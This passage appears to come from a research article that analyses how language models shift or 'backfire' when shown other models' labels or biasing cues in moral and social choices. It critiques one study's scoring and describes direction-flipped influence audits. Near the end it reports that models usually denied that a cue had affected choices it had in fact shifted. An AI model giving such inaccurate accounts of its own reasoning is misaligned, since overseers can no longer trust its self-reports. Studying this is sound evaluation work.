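| Both answers with explanations | +0.13 | −0.58 | +0.53 | −0.27 |
| Only the sender's answer, with its explanation | +0.76 | −0.03 | +0.53 | −0.23 |
| Both labels without explanations | +0.53 | −0.09 | +0.45 | −0.26 |

Removing a model's own earlier answer almost eliminated backfire in qwen-72b but hardly changed it in llama-70b. The researchers conclude that seeing its earlier answer seems to make a model less open to influence, and that access to the reasoning behind a label makes it more stable. They still interpret the negative scores as models reinforcing their own judgement when they see an opposing one, and compare this with backfire in people.

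The study's formulas suggest another explanation, which is an inference and not one that Laustsen and colleagues draw. A receiver can get a negative score just by repeating the answer on display. Suppose it labelled a text 1 in three of ten first-round runs and 0 in the other seven, and that it always repeats whichever answer it sees in the second round:

| The receiver sees | First-round rate of the sender's label | Second-round rate | Shift |
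|---|---|---|---|
| Its own 0 and the sender's 1 | 30% | 0% | −0.30 |
| Its own 1 and the sender's 0 | 70% | 0% | −0.70 |

The shifts add up to −1.00, the worst possible backfire score, even though the receiver ignored the sender completely. Any other mix of first-round answers would give the same total, because the two first-round rates always add up to 100%.

When both models have given both labels, the net score has an implicit baseline of 50%. If c is the receiver's average adoption rate over the two directions, its net score is 2c − 1, which equals the corrected score (c − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5). A receiver that keeps its displayed answer more than half the time therefore has a negative net score.

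For qwen-72b with llama-70b as the sender, influence in these cases was +0.14 and backfire −0.63, for a net score of −0.49. Despite the negative score, the receiver adopted the sender's label about 25% of the time. With gpt-20b as the sender, influence was +0.59 and backfire −0.15, which corresponds to an adoption rate of 72%. Laustsen and colleagues suggest that receivers hold their own view more firmly when given a poor explanation. The results are also consistent with poor explanations failing to change the displayed answer, since llama-70b's explanations averaged 7 words and gpt-20b's averaged 23.

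The study lacks a re-ask control, in which the receiver would see its own answer and explanation but nothing from the sender. If qwen-72b switched labels 5% of the time under this control, the 25% adoption rate would score +0.22, meaning llama-70b had persuaded it. If it switched 40% of the time, the score would be −0.24, which would support backfire. Removing the receiver's own answer can't distinguish these possibilities, because a receiver might need to see its earlier reasoning to defend it against an opponent.

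Laustsen and colleagues ran a check in which the sender agreed with the receiver, and found almost no shifts in most models. This doesn't fill the gap, because the check used only texts that the receiver had labelled the same way in all ten runs. On those texts, repeating the displayed answer changes nothing. Backfire can appear only on texts that received both labels, which made up about 5% of the sarcasm texts for qwen-72b.

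llama-70b's score stayed at −0.23 without a visible answer, so a visible answer doesn't explain it. In cases where qwen-72b always gave the same label, llama-70b's backfire was −0.50 when that label was 0 and only −0.03 when it was 1. This looks like a general drift towards label 1 in the second round, which counts as backfire when the sender says 0 and as persuasion when the sender says 1.

The smaller llama-8b makes this easier to see. With llama-70b as the sender, llama-8b had an influence score of +0.93 when the sender always labelled the text 1, and a backfire score of −0.91 when the sender always labelled it 0. On 369 texts that both models had always labelled 0, llama-8b still switched to 1 in 83% of second-round runs. Backfire can't have caused those switches, because the models already agreed.

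### Pushing in both directions

Reversing the message is a good way to find such drift. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which models chose between two options with no cue, with a cue favouring option A, and with a matching cue favouring option B. The cues included a user's stated preference, a claimed survey result and a set of examples. The tests covered five model families, with and without reasoning, on three sets of moral or social choices.

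| Task | Average shift with a cue | Average shift when rerun without a cue | Backfire, as a share of significant effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which group of people to save | 15.0 points | 1.1 points | 17.7% |
| BBQ, a test of social bias | 17.7 points | 1.7 points | 10.5% |
| DailyDilemmas, everyday conflicts between values | 12.3 points | 2.5 points | 0.2% |

This design rules out most other explanations for a negative score. The baseline comes from the same model and the same choices, and the reruns show that sampling error is small compared with the effects. The model gives a fresh answer in each condition, so it has no earlier answer to repeat.

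The backfire percentages count only conditions with a significant effect, so they don't show how often cues backfired overall. They also depend on how well the cues worked. If no cue had any effect, some results would still be significant by chance, and about half of those would count as backfire. The 0.2% on DailyDilemmas is therefore good evidence that cues there rarely backfired. Blandfort and colleagues attribute the low figure to the structure of that task, in which the cues favoured an abstract value that the options didn't name.

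Backfire was also concentrated in particular models. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 moved in the opposite direction to the cue in 75% of its significant effects on the choice of whom to save and 73% on BBQ, while DeepSeek's models almost never did on BBQ. Survey results and vague claims about what people prefer backfired most often. When a model already favoured saving one group, cues against that preference backfired in 26.1% of significant effects, compared with 13.1% for cues that supported it. Regression to the mean would have pulled these models towards an even split, not further towards the option they already favoured.

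A negative result can still mean different things. In a small pilot, the researchers tested GPT-5.2 without reasoning on three more realistic decisions. The common shift is the average of the two cued results minus the result without a cue, and it occurs whichever option the cue favours. The directional effect is half the difference between the two cued results, and it is positive if the model follows the cue.

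| Decision and option counted | No cue | Cue against the option | Cue for the option | Common shift | Directional effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care: treat patients arriving on foot first | 47% | 88% | 81% | +37.5 points | −3.5 points |
| Wildfire: evacuate the wealthy area first | 14% | 33% | 48% | +26.5 points | +7.5 points |
| Visas: process the Christian-affiliated group first | 89% | 98% | 11% | −34.5 points | −43.5 points |

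In the emergency case, stating that the chief of medicine preferred to treat private-ambulance patients first cut their share from 53% to 12%. This is a large backfire compared with no cue. But stating the opposite preference also cut their share, to 19%, so which group the chief preferred made little difference. Mentioning any preference may have prompted the model to favour the patients who seemed poorer. A cue that mentioned both groups without favouring either would test this.

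In the visa case, by contrast, the model moved against the cue both times. The Christian-affiliated group's share fell from 89% to 11% when the cue favored that group and rose to 98% when the cue favored the Muslim-affiliated group. A common drift can't move the share in opposite directions, so this is the pilot's clearest evidence of backfire, though it comes from only one model and one pair of messages.

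Asking the receiver why its choice changed is a poor substitute for these comparisons. For a sample of the choices, Blandfort and colleagues asked the model whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence it and whether that had worked. In 78% of the trials with significant backfire, the model correctly identified the cue but said that it had not affected the choice. In DeepSeek's few backfires on the choice of whom to save, however, the model acknowledged the cue's effect 92% of the time.
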